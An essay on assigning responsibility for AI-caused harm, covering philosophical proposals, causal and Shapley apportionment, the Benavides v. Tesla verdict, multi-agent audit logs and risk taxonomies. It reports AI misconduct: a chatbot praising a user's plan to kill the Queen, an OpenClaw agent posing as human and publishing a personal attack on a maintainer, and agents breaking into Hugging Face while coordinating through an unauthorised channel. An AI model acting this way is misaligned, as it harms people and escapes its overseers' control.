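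Even a good standard does not settle whether this death was a misfortune. A careful human expert could have made the same mistake if the scan was misleading, but a human who missed a sign that any expert would have noticed might have been careless. Because nobody can see how the system reached its conclusion, an investigator may be unable to tell which comparison applies, and should say so.

Reasonable decisions can also add up to a disaster. Suppose 20 electricity companies on one continent each buy an AI agent and test it properly, but without access to the other 19. Each agent cuts its network's links to neighbouring networks when they become unstable, as a prudent engineer would. One stormy night all 20 agents do this within a second, and the whole continent loses power. None of the companies did anything wrong, unlike the three passers-by who ignored the man under the beam.

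Here the investigator should find out whose job it was to test the agents together. If a regulator had that duty and neglected it, the regulator is to blame. If nobody had the duty, someone may still be to blame for seeing the danger and doing nothing. But if nobody could reasonably have seen it, 20 sensible decisions combined to cause the blackout and nobody is to blame. The public still deserves an explanation, and the victims may need compensation.

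So when everyone acted reasonably, there is usually no blame to assign. Sparrow's aircraft is a harder case if its makers and commanders took every reasonable precaution and it bombed the surrendering soldiers anyway. The bombing looks like an atrocity rather than an accident because the aircraft seems to have had its own reasons for killing them. If it did, the aircraft itself may have done wrong, though nobody can yet properly blame it. If it did not, the deaths resemble those caused by a faulty shell. This is the most plausible case of blame with no one to bear it, and it depends on a dispute about machine minds that no investigator can settle.

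Every party to a disaster will claim to have acted reasonably. Before accepting this, an investigator should ask which precautions each party did not take and why, as a court would in a negligence case.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Several philosophers think people can fill a gap by taking responsibility for harm that was not their fault. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that a senior commander or politician accept responsibility in advance for whatever an army's autonomous weapons do. Anyone who took the post would have to accept blame and punishment, even if they had no other connection to what a weapon did. Champagne and Tonkens compare this to a patient who accepts the risks of an operation by consenting to it, and to someone who takes on new duties with a new job.

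Their proposal would give the victims a named person to hold responsible and give that person a strong motive to keep dangerous weapons out of use. Kiener objects that a declaration cannot make the commander deserve blame, because that depends on whether she was at fault. The law could still punish her without fault, but if she may not refuse responsibility, she could be punished for war crimes she had no way to foresee. Letting her refuse can leave the gap open.

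Kiener proposes that people take on answerability instead of blame. He compares this to promising, because a promise creates a new obligation that the person who receives it can insist on or waive. In the careful grid case, the head of the company could tell the families that she owes them an explanation, and they would then have a right to one. She could take on this obligation even after the blackout, but a stranger could not, because the offer means something only if it comes from a person involved in developing or using the system.

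Taking answerability is optional, so possibly no one will do it. But Kiener thinks it can be a duty after severe harm if no one else could meaningfully do it, and that institutions could make it a condition of some jobs. Taking answerability would not compensate anyone for their losses. The head of the company also might be able to explain why she used the agent but not why it issued the command.

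Goetze starts from what we already expect of parents, who should apologise and help clean up if their child pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner. He calls their connection to the child's behaviour moral entanglement, because it is unclear where their influence ends and the child's own agency begins. Developers have a similar connection to an AI system, since they chose its training data and rewards and decided when it was ready. They should therefore apologise for the harm it does, explain it, make amends and change the system, even if they are not to blame.

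This gives developers a reason to act when nobody has asked them to. It gives less guidance on how much each person should do. Goetze holds that the duty is stronger the more the connection matters to a person's identity. A devoted junior engineer might then owe more than an investor who never thinks about the system, although the investor had more power over it. If the engineer is also the only one who apologises, she may end up in a moral crumple zone that she entered voluntarily.

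To avoid this, Lang and colleagues want clinicians, hospitals, programmers and the programmers' companies each to take some responsibility for errors like the radiologist's, so that no single person carries all of it. Their proposal is voluntary too, and they leave open whether it would work outside medicine.

### Danaher's argument that some gaps are welcome

Danaher thinks we should not always try to fill a responsibility gap. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which whatever a person does leaves one of her obligations unmet. Doctors who had too few ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic faced such choices. People sometimes deny that a choice is tragic, and sometimes they make it and live with the guilt. They can also hand it to someone else, but that person may then suffer, like the content moderators who watch traumatic material so that other social media users don't have to.

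A machine can make the choice without suffering, but people get the full benefit only if they do not then look for someone to hold responsible for what it chose. Danaher's conditions are that people should be confident that the system is reliable and takes the competing obligations into account, and that they should discuss openly beforehand whether the choice is really tragic. If the machine causes serious, unexpected harm, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims.

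Little of this argument applies to a catastrophe. During the blackout, the grid agent might have to choose between cutting power to a hospital and cutting it to a water-treatment plant. If people had agreed in advance to let the agent make such choices, it could be right to blame no one for the choice it made. But that agreement would not excuse anyone for the power shortage or for carelessly letting the agent run the network.

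Danaher also says that much of the benefit comes from relieving people of the duty to make these choices. But when a mistake could kill thousands, people still need a strong duty to check what the system is doing. He suggests that an opaque system may sometimes be better than one that makes every trade-off explicit, but after a catastrophe, that opacity would make it harder to learn what went wrong. An insurance fund designed for ordinary accidents might also run out of money.

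### Crimes without a guilty mind

Criminal law can leave no one guilty even when someone is to blame, because serious crimes usually require a guilty mind, such as an intention to commit the crime. English law treats someone who encourages a crime as if she had committed it, but only if she meant to encourage it. The encouragement can be slight. In *R v Giannetto* (1997), the court gave the example of a husband who says "oh goody" when another man tells him he is going to kill the husband's wife.

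Krook applies this rule to Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot in December 2021 that he was an assassin and planned to kill the Queen. It called his plan "very wise" and assured him he could carry it out. Police arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook thinks a human who said these things would probably have been guilty of encouraging him, but the law does not recognise a chatbot as having a mind. Chail himself was guilty, so the case lacked only an accomplice whom the law could hold guilty.

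The gap is wider if the person who carries out the crime is innocent. When a criminal tricks a courier into delivering a bomb, the law treats the criminal as the bomber. Krook worries that an AI agent could take the criminal's place. Agents can already hire people for physical tasks on a website called RentAHuman, where one agent asked for somebody to bring its user a cold Pepsi in Barcelona. An agent could divide a crime into errands that look just as harmless.

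Krook considers three situations, and they leave different problems:

- If a user tells a team of agents to commit a crime and they hire people to help, the user has a guilty mind. The difficulty is proving it through a long chain of agents and errands.
- If the user is anonymous, there may be a guilty person whom nobody can identify.
- If the user gave lawful instructions and the agent chose a criminal method, there may be no guilty mind at all.

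Krook proposes to close the gap by making users and hired workers strictly liable, meaning guilty without proof of fault, for risks that are common knowledge. He would also make it a crime to knowingly get around an AI's safeguards, and would hold developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. Strict liability is hard to justify for a catastrophe because it usually applies to minor offences that carry little stigma, and a conviction for mass killing would carry a great deal. A law against running a powerful agent without required safeguards would be easier to defend, because it would punish people for something they chose to do and could apply before anyone was hurt.

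Some serious crimes also require only negligence, as the manslaughter convictions of Airbus and Air France show. So if somebody was careless with an agent, a prosecutor may not need to prove that anyone intended the harm. If nobody was careless, as in the careful grid case, the lack of a conviction is not a defect in the law.

### Constitutive unaccountability

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible. In these arrangements, nobody can justify what happened, submit to judgement and face consequences. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability" because the arrangement itself rules accountability out. Accountability may become possible if the arrangement changes.

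They developed their framework in three stages. In March 2026 they searched a database of academic publications and got 472 results. After screening these and following citations, they selected 15 papers and sorted passages from them into recurring conditions. They then revised the list using 27 interviews with AI professionals, which they had collected for a broader project. Finally, they turned the resulting 20 conditions, grouped into nine categories, into 20 questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

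| Source of the problem | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Actor network dynamics | So many people, firms or agents contribute that no one can answer for the result |
| | Sanction incapacity | The party held to account cannot be sued or punished |
| | Regulatory gap | The rules are unclear, or the people they cover do not know them |
| Technological | Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain an output or trace it to its source |
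| | Moral incapacity | The party held to account cannot understand or learn from consequences |
| | Temporal rationalization | The system outpaces its overseers, or knowledge about it fades over time |
| Normative | Accountability displacement | People shift responsibility to others, to the AI or to someone with no real authority |
| | Ideological rationalization | People describe AI as inevitable or beyond human control |
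| | Economic-driven prioritization | Speed and profit come before accountability |

The paper also identifies eight links in which one category reinforces another. For example, commercial secrecy makes systems harder to explain, which makes them harder to oversee.

Their main example is an OpenClaw agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular programming library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him. It had presented itself as human, and no one could identify its operator for over a week. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw supported the agent. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in OpenClaw.

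That number looks worse than it is, because several of the questions are about whether the AI is a legal person, or could understand punishment and learn from it. Every current AI system would fail those questions, even one whose owner was known, careful and willing to pay. An unidentified operator can also still be to blame, even if nobody ever finds out who it was.

The paper acknowledges that it used few papers and only one case, and that OpenClaw's unusual autonomy may partly explain the high count. It adds that most of the conditions can be remedied in principle. A company can name the person who answers for each system, and a legislature can make carelessness cost companies more than it saves them. No reform would make a present-day AI feel remorse, so for that condition the paper suggests making people liable regardless of fault or restricting where the system may operate.

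## Dividing responsibility into shares

In the original grid case, unlike the careful one, the developer, the company and the operator could all be to blame. A court or an insurer will want to know how much of the $4 billion loss each should answer for. Some methods calculate these shares from what each party caused, while others rely on people's judgments of how badly each party behaved.

A causal method needs a statement of what led to the blackout. Let D be the flaw in the developer's agent, C the company's automatic execution and O the operator's approval. The flaw produced the unsafe command, and either the setting or the approval was enough to make it run:

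harm = D and (C or O)

On the day of the blackout, all three were present.

### The but-for test

Lawyers usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened but for a particular factor. Without the flaw, there would have been no unsafe command and no blackout. Automatic execution and the operator's approval were each enough to release the command, so removing only one of them would not have prevented the blackout, and the flaw is the only but-for cause.

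This result lets the company and the operator each truthfully offer the excuse that the other would have caused the blackout anyway, although it could not have happened without at least one of them. Tort lawyers have a test that avoids this problem, the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. The flaw and automatic execution were together enough to cause the blackout, and neither was enough alone, so both count as causes. The same reasoning applies to the flaw and the approval. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares NESS with a mathematical definition of causation he developed with Judea Pearl. All three factors are causes by either standard, but identifying them as causes does not show how much each contributed.

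### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, grade a cause by how close it came to being decisive. Its degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other factors that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If she wins 6–5, every vote for her was decisive, and each of those six voters has a degree of 1.

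In the grid case, the outcome already depends on the developer's flaw, so k is 0 and the flaw gets 1. Automatic execution becomes decisive once we take away the approval. That is one change, so k is 1 and automatic execution gets 1/2. The approval gets 1/2 for the same reason.

These numbers add up to 2, and the six voters' numbers add up to 6. They are not shares of a whole, so a court could not multiply them by $4 billion to work out who owes what.

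The result also depends on how much detail the model includes. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. If the model includes only who threw, each has a degree of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree is 0. Now suppose the operator's approval released the command at once, while automatic execution would have released it when his 20 seconds were up. The operator is then in Suzy's position and the company is in Billy's. If the model includes which of them released the command, the company's decision has a degree of 0, because its employee clicked a few seconds before the software would have acted.

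### Shapley shares

The Shapley value does produce shares that add up to 1. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who cooperate. To divide a harm, we imagine the factors arriving one at a time and charge the harm to the factor whose arrival completes it. A factor's share is its average over every possible order of arrival:

share of i = (1 / n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(i and the factors before it) − v(the factors before it)]

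Here n is the number of factors, and v is 1 if a set of factors is enough to cause the harm and 0 otherwise. Three factors can arrive in 3! = 6 orders.

| Order of arrival | Factor that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| D, C, O | C |
| D, O, C | O |
| C, D, O | D |
| C, O, D | D |
| O, D, C | D |
| O, C, D | D |

The flaw completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. Automatic execution and the approval each complete it in one order, so each has a share of 1/6. The developer would owe about $2.67 billion, and the company and the operator would owe about $667 million each.

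These shares depend on how an investigator describes the facts. Suppose she counts two decisions by the company, turning on automatic execution and leaving it on after a near miss, and the command would have run automatically only because of both. There are now four factors and 24 orders. The developer's share falls to 7/12, and each of the company's decisions gets 1/12, which keeps the company's total at 1/6. The operator's share rises from 1/6 to 1/4 only because the investigator described the company's conduct in more detail.

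She might instead treat the operator as part of the company, since it employed him and decided how he worked. Both the developer and the company were then necessary for the blackout, so each gets 1/2.

### Why the company and the operator come out equal

Both causal formulas give the company and the operator the same number. So would any more sophisticated method that considers only the structure "C or O", because swapping C and O leaves that structure unchanged.

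The structure leaves out what each of them knew, how long each had to decide and whether each could have stopped the command.

Chockler and Halpern have a second measure, the degree of blame, which takes knowledge into account. It is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what she believed before she acted or, alternatively, what she ought to have believed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

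In the grid case, suppose the company should have seen a 10% chance that the agent would issue a dangerous command during the year, and should have expected the operator to approve half of such commands. Automatic execution has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 if he approves and 1 if he doesn't. The company's degree of blame is 0.1 × (0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.075. The operator sees a command that looks routine and has reason to think 1 in 10,000 such commands is dangerous. His degree of blame is 0.0001 × 1/2 = 0.00005, so the company's is 1,500 times as high.

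That is a great improvement, but the measure still doesn't account for whether he could have stopped anything. If a warning on his screen had raised the probability that the command was dangerous to 80%, his degree of blame would be 0.4, far above the company's, even though refusing would have achieved nothing. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that they deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, both of which seem necessary for judging moral responsibility.

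### Comparative fault

Comparative fault leaves more to judgement. A jury or judge decides which parties were at fault and assigns each a percentage of the responsibility, considering how badly that party behaved and how much its conduct contributed to the harm.

Suppose a jury in the grid case assigns 45% to the developer, 50% to the company and 5% to the operator, who approved the command without reading it. Zero would be easier to defend for the operator, because he could not have stopped it. Even 5% of this loss is $200 million, which no control-room operator could pay.

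No one can calculate that the company deserves 50% rather than 55%, and another jury might well choose differently. Each percentage point is worth $40 million, so an investigator advising a court or board should give a range and explain which facts would change it. For example, if the developer hid its test results, much of the company's share should move to the developer.

### Several liability and joint and several liability

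How much money the victims get depends on the liability rule as well as the percentages. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victims may collect the whole loss from any liable party, which can then try to recover anything it paid beyond its own share from the others.

Suppose the developer can pay only $0.5 billion, the operator can pay nothing and the company can pay up to $3.5 billion.

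| | Share of fault | Share of the loss | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 45% | $1.8 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Company | 50% | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Operator | 5% | $0.2 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Total | 100% | $4.0 billion | $2.5 billion | $4.0 billion |

(If vicarious liability made the company pay the operator's $0.2 billion as well, the victims would recover $2.7 billion under several liability.)

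The two rules differ over who bears the loss when a party at fault has no money. Supporters of joint and several liability argue that another party at fault should bear it, rather than a victim who was not at fault. But under that rule the company in this example pays 87.5% of the loss for half the fault, and has little hope of recovering the excess. Under a pure version of the rule, a rich party with 1% of the fault might have to pay everything. Many American states therefore limit the rule or combine it with several liability.

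Under several liability, the amount the victims recover depends on how the jury divides the fault. Moving ten points from the company to the developer would cost them $400 million, because the developer has nothing more to pay. The company would therefore have a strong reason to blame the developer, and the victims to blame the company. Investigators can guard against this pressure by deciding who was at fault before they look at who can pay. Even under joint and several liability, if the company could pay only $3 billion, the victims would be half a billion short unless somebody had arranged insurance or a fund beforehand.

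### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

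McGee settled with the victims' side. Tesla did not, and Fortune (2025) reports that it turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes. The percentages became dollars in three steps:

1. The jury valued the harm at $129 million. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that $59 million of this was for Benavides Leon's parents, and the remaining $70 million was for Angulo.
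2. Tesla owed 33% of each amount, which is $19.47 million and $23.1 million, or $42.57 million in total. Florida generally applies several liability, so Tesla did not owe McGee's 67%.
3. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, not to compensate. That brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million.

Tesla's 33% share of the fault did not reduce the punitive damages, because these concern its own conduct. Tesla therefore owes nearly twice the value of the whole harm. Anyone who cites the case as a model for dividing responsibility should give both Tesla's share of the fault and the total it owes.

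In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause, since he admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. His admission shows that his inattention was a but-for cause, but a crash can have more than one. Tesla's stronger argument was that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

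The plaintiffs claimed that the warnings were inadequate and that the car should have blocked Autopilot on roads like this one, used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla's point about the accelerator answers the claim about braking better than the claims about blocking Autopilot and adding a camera, because McGee might have watched the road if Autopilot had been unavailable or a camera had caught him looking away. Tesla called this speculation, and it is certainly harder to test than the claim about braking, because it depends on what McGee would have done.

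Tesla is appealing to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Part of the dispute is about punitive damages, which Florida law generally limits to three times the compensatory damages. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that the limit should be three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, or $127.71 million. According to the brief, the trial court based the limit on the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. The Chamber objects that under this approach, a defendant who was 1% responsible for a $1 million loss could owe $10,000 in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. One could reply that another party's fault doesn't make a defendant's conduct any less reckless.

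The Chamber also argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages here to about the amount of compensation Tesla owes, and that Florida law allows none because the car met industry standards.

| If the appeal court | Tesla would owe |
|---|---|
| Upholds the judgment | $242.57 million |
| Limits punitive damages to three times Tesla's share | $170.28 million |
| Limits punitive damages to the amount of Tesla's share | $85.14 million |
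| Removes punitive damages | $42.57 million |
| Rules that Tesla is not liable | Nothing |

The division of 67% to 33% still stands, but it is not final, because the appeal court could also order a new trial. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence more than supported it. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeal court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla was urging the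 court to vacate the verdict.

Even if the verdict stands, it will be a limited guide to a case like the blackout. McGee both chose to use Autopilot and was supposed to supervise it, so there was no company between him and the developer. The percentages on the verdict form also don't show how the jurors reached them.

### Why blame need not add up to 100

Percentages of legal responsibility add up to 100 because they divide a single sum of damages. Trellis' *Special Verdict Form*, for another Tesla crash case, tells jurors that "your assigned percentages must add up to 100%".

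Moral blame has no fixed total for people to divide. If two robbers beat a shopkeeper to death, each is fully guilty of murder, and a third robber would not have made the first two less guilty. In the careful grid case, 500 people die and nobody is to blame, so an investigator who assumed that the shares of blame must add up to 100% would have to blame someone who didn't deserve it.

A party's legal share can also change when its conduct does not. Suppose the jury in the original grid case learns that a regulator ignored a warning, and assigns the regulator 20%. If the other shares shrink in proportion, the company's share falls from 50% to 40%.

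Other people's involvement can make someone less blameworthy by changing what they could reasonably believe, but not by increasing the number of people at fault. An engineer who reasonably relied on a colleague to check her work was less careless than one who knew that nobody would check it.

An investigator should describe in words what each party did wrong and how serious it was, and use percentages only to decide how much each party pays. "The operator was 5% at fault" could mean that he made a trivial mistake, or that he made a serious one while others did much worse.

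### The evidence a division needs

A claim that a harm would have happened anyway is about events that never took place, so to test it in the grid case, engineers would have to run the agent again on the same inputs with the flaw corrected. Dividing the fault also takes evidence of what each party knew. The investigator will already have collected much of this evidence when establishing what authority the agent had.

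The party that holds the evidence may have an interest in the result. In *Benavides*, a forensic expert working for the plaintiffs recovered data that Tesla had denied having, according to TribLive. Tesla said it had made a mistake, not deliberately withheld the data, and said in its motion that the judge found no bad faith. Missy Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, said in a podcast that the data showed the car had detected the parked SUV but did not warn McGee or brake. She was not a neutral witness, but her account is evidence about Tesla's part in the crash that McGee's admission could not have provided.

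It is harder to trace a cause when several AI agents pass work to one another. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a system for this. Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. A record that nobody can alter unnoticed stores all of this. After an accident, the system works in four steps:

1. It rules out commands whose effects never reached the harm.
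2. It finds the smallest sets of actions whose removal would have prevented the harm, holding other facts fixed where necessary. Each action gets 1 divided by the number of actions in its set plus the number of facts held fixed. In the simple model of the grid case, removing the flaw is enough by itself, so it gets 1. Removing automatic execution and the approval together is also enough, so they get 1/2 each, as they did before.
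3. It runs the events again without the supposed cause, to confirm that the harm becomes less likely.
4. It reports separately what duty each agent had, whether the agent breached it, whether the agent's conduct contributed to the harm and how bad the harm was.

The fourth step is the most useful because it can distinguish between the company and the operator when the causal numbers cannot. Du and Chen illustrate this with an agent that sends a harmful command if it has received a message from an innocent agent, and behaves well otherwise. Without the message, the harm would not have happened, so the innocent agent is a true cause. But it breached no duty, so it is not culpable under Audita.

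Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of AI agents solving mathematics problems. In one team, 95% to 98% of the failures had joint causes, typically an agent that made an error and another that should have caught it. Du and Chen scored each method by how far its answers were from the correct ones, with 0 as a perfect score. A language model that read the logs and named a culprit scored 0.589, a method based on Shapley values scored 0.223, and the version of Audita meant for practical use scored 0.159. But they derived the correct answers from the same account of duty and causation that Audita uses, which favours Audita. With the smallest model they tried, the Shapley method did better than Audita.

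Tests with simulated robot accidents suggest that a chatbot asked to read an incident log may blame the wrong party. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, the language models named a culprit in every run, although they could have answered "none". In other accidents, a robot struck a maintenance worker because someone had failed to order a halt. When the list of candidates left out whoever had failed to give the order, the models blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs. A human investigator could make the same mistake by listing only people who did something on the day and leaving out the manager who could have withdrawn the agent's powers.

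Audita's findings depend on the duties people enter into it. When Du and Chen changed only these duties, the findings on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. If the grid company wrote a rule that its operator must fully check every command within 20 seconds, Audita could find him in breach whenever he approved a bad one, and he would be back in a moral crumple zone. An investigator should therefore ask who wrote the duties and whether anyone could have carried them out.

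The system's guarantees also assume that engineers can repeat a run exactly, that nobody has stolen a signing key and that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. Developers that run models on their own servers often cannot repeat a run exactly, so the third step would give them probabilities instead of proof. The last assumption is also doubtful. The agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and if the record had left out those messages, Audita could have cleared agents that were involved. Du and Chen intend their results as evidence for courts, regulators and insurers to weigh, and warn that the degrees are not shares of liability.

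## Choosing between misaligned AI and human failure as the explanation

A jury can divide the fault for the blackout without deciding what kind of disaster it was, but investigators who want to prevent another one have to decide. They could conclude that the agent was misaligned, because it pursued aims or used methods that nobody intended, or that a company gave control of its network to a system it had not checked. Both may be true, but the explanation that reaches the headlines will probably attract most of the money and attention.

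If people blame the disaster on how authority was delegated, they may study managers and contracts but overlook a dangerous tendency in the model. Blaming misalignment, on the other hand, may let the managers avoid responsibility.

### How classifications of risk decide in advance

If an inquiry starts from an existing classification of AI risks, that classification may partly determine whether it chooses misaligned AI or human failure as the explanation. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. They borrow the method from safety engineers, who use a tree of yes-or-no questions to check that they have covered every possible failure.

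| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Can we identify one group as primarily accountable for creating the AI? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
| Did its creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference |
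| Were they acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponization |

If the answer to every question is yes, the harm is Type 6, state weaponization. Critch and Russell's real-world example of Type 1 is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the American stock market in minutes.

The blackout in the original grid case is probably Type 4, because the developer had seen unsafe commands and shipped the agent anyway. The grid company hardly affects this classification, since the questions are about the AI's creators. None of the questions is about whether the AI did what its creators wanted, so a misaligned system could fall under any of the first four types. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, automated companies trade mainly with one another until they are using up the farmland and drinking water that people need. The companies'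 objectives are misaligned with human survival, but Critch and Russell classify the story under diffusion of responsibility.

Critch and Russell chose this emphasis because they thought most research on large-scale risk had concentrated on a single misaligned system, and they wanted to draw attention to misuse and interactions between systems. They also admit that a classification can cover every case and still be useless, like one that sorts disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Theirs is useful for finding people to question, but an engineer could not use it to work out what to repair.

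*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 descriptions of risks from 74 documents. It classifies the cause in the 1,480 descriptions with enough detail as a decision or action by humans, one by an AI system, or "other", which covers risks that arise from people and AI together and descriptions that leave the cause unclear. Only 21% of the classified risks are "other", and the remaining 79% are attributed to either humans or AI.

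Classifying risks as caused by AI or by humans reflects how people describe disasters more than how disasters happen. "An agent issues an unsafe command" would count as caused by AI, and "a company lets an unreliable agent run its network" as caused by humans, even when both describe the same blackout. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from interactions between human decisions and AI behaviour, which the documents they reviewed seldom discussed.

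A third approach is to look beyond the machine and the person using it. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) write that analysts usually divide risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where someone uses it unethically. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. The remedy for misuse is to change a malicious person's motives or access, and the remedy for an accident is to make an engineer more careful or competent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a structural category for cases where changing one person's behaviour would do little to change the risk. They compare these cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

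They apply this to the Uber crash in Tempe. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

Classifying a catastrophe as structural can also hide fault. Pressure from competitors explains why a manager took a risk, but it does not show that she had to take it. An investigator can check whether other companies under similar pressure kept their safeguards in place.

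### Krueger's objection to the word "accident"

The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objected to the division into accidents and misuse for a different reason. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, which is about existential risk (risk to humanity's survival), he argued that calling such a disaster an accident absolves the people who researched, built or deployed the technology. He wrote that they should have known better, and that some of them almost certainly did. In his view, neither good intentions nor a failure to predict the particular way the system went wrong would excuse them.

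Steven Byrnes replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time. If someone drives with his eyes closed on a dare and crashes into a shop, we can call the crash an accident and still blame him. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also wanted to keep a word for disasters that nobody wanted, because newcomers tend to assume that anyone worried about AI is worried about villains. He kept having to explain that he meant a system that kills people even though those who switched it on did not want it to.

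When another commenter suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness", Rob Bensinger objected that researchers who heard about "recklessness risk" would find nothing in their own thoughts that felt reckless and conclude that the warning was for somebody else. He also thought the term would start arguments about developers' psychology and distract from the AI's properties. He himself disliked "accident" because it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

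Krueger replied to Byrnes that a known side effect is not an accident. Rohin Shah said that when people call a product's failure an "accident", they often blame the company, as they blamed Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but thought "accident" would still encourage people to believe that developers only need to be more careful, even though competition pushes them to be less careful.

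This disagreement is partly about a word, but more importantly about what the classification is for. If someone tried to use AI to become a dictator but failed to align it and lost control, Bensinger would count that as an accident, because the disaster would unfold much like any other loss of control, whatever the person had wanted. That makes sense for an engineer who wants to stop such a system, but it would be absurd for a prosecutor to treat the would-be dictator like a careful researcher who had bad luck.

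### The legal scale from intent to accident

Criminal law avoids much of the argument over "accident" by using several levels of fault instead of two. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, has four. Harms for which nobody was at fault fall below the lowest level.

| Level | State of mind | What it would mean for the grid developer |
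|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants the harm | It sells the agent in order to cause a blackout |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain the harm will follow | It sells the agent for its fee, though in its tests every storm ended in a blackout |
| Recklessness | Knows of a substantial, unjustifiable risk and takes it | It has seen some unsafe commands and ships the agent anyway |
| Negligence | Should have known of such a risk but did not | It skips tests that any careful developer would run |
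| No fault | Took reasonable care | It tests thoroughly and finds nothing, as in the careful grid case |

On this scale, Byrnes's distinction separates purpose from the levels below it. The known side effects Krueger describes belong under knowledge or recklessness, and he is right that "accident" is a poor name for them. The scale also answers half of Bensinger's objection, since a developer can be negligent without ever having a reckless thought. In the original grid case, the developer looks reckless. The company could be reckless or negligent, depending on whether it had seen the test results.

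The other half of Bensinger's objection still applies. The scale measures what people knew and wanted, so two developers at the same level may have built very different agents. One agent might have misread a sensor, while the other might have learned that it could save money by ignoring safety limits. The next customer could not tell from a finding of recklessness which kind of agent it was buying.

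### The dispute over "rogue" agents

After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, this argument moved from internet forums to newspapers and official inquiries. Many reports said that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) said the phrase unhelpfully anthropomorphizes agents and obscures important issues. Fortune (2026) observed that the phrase is convenient for AI companies, because if the public thinks agents act autonomously, the people who built them no longer seem responsible.

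Nguyen and colleagues, who presented the incident as 64 days of human decisions, object to "misaligned" as well as "rogue". They write that a model's outputs do not reflect any intent or knowledge of its own and are simply the result of human processes and decisions. Their report for Princeton University instead uses "AI model hazards" to mean conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards for which companies can be held accountable. They warn that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour rather than managers' decisions may end up building the company's defence.

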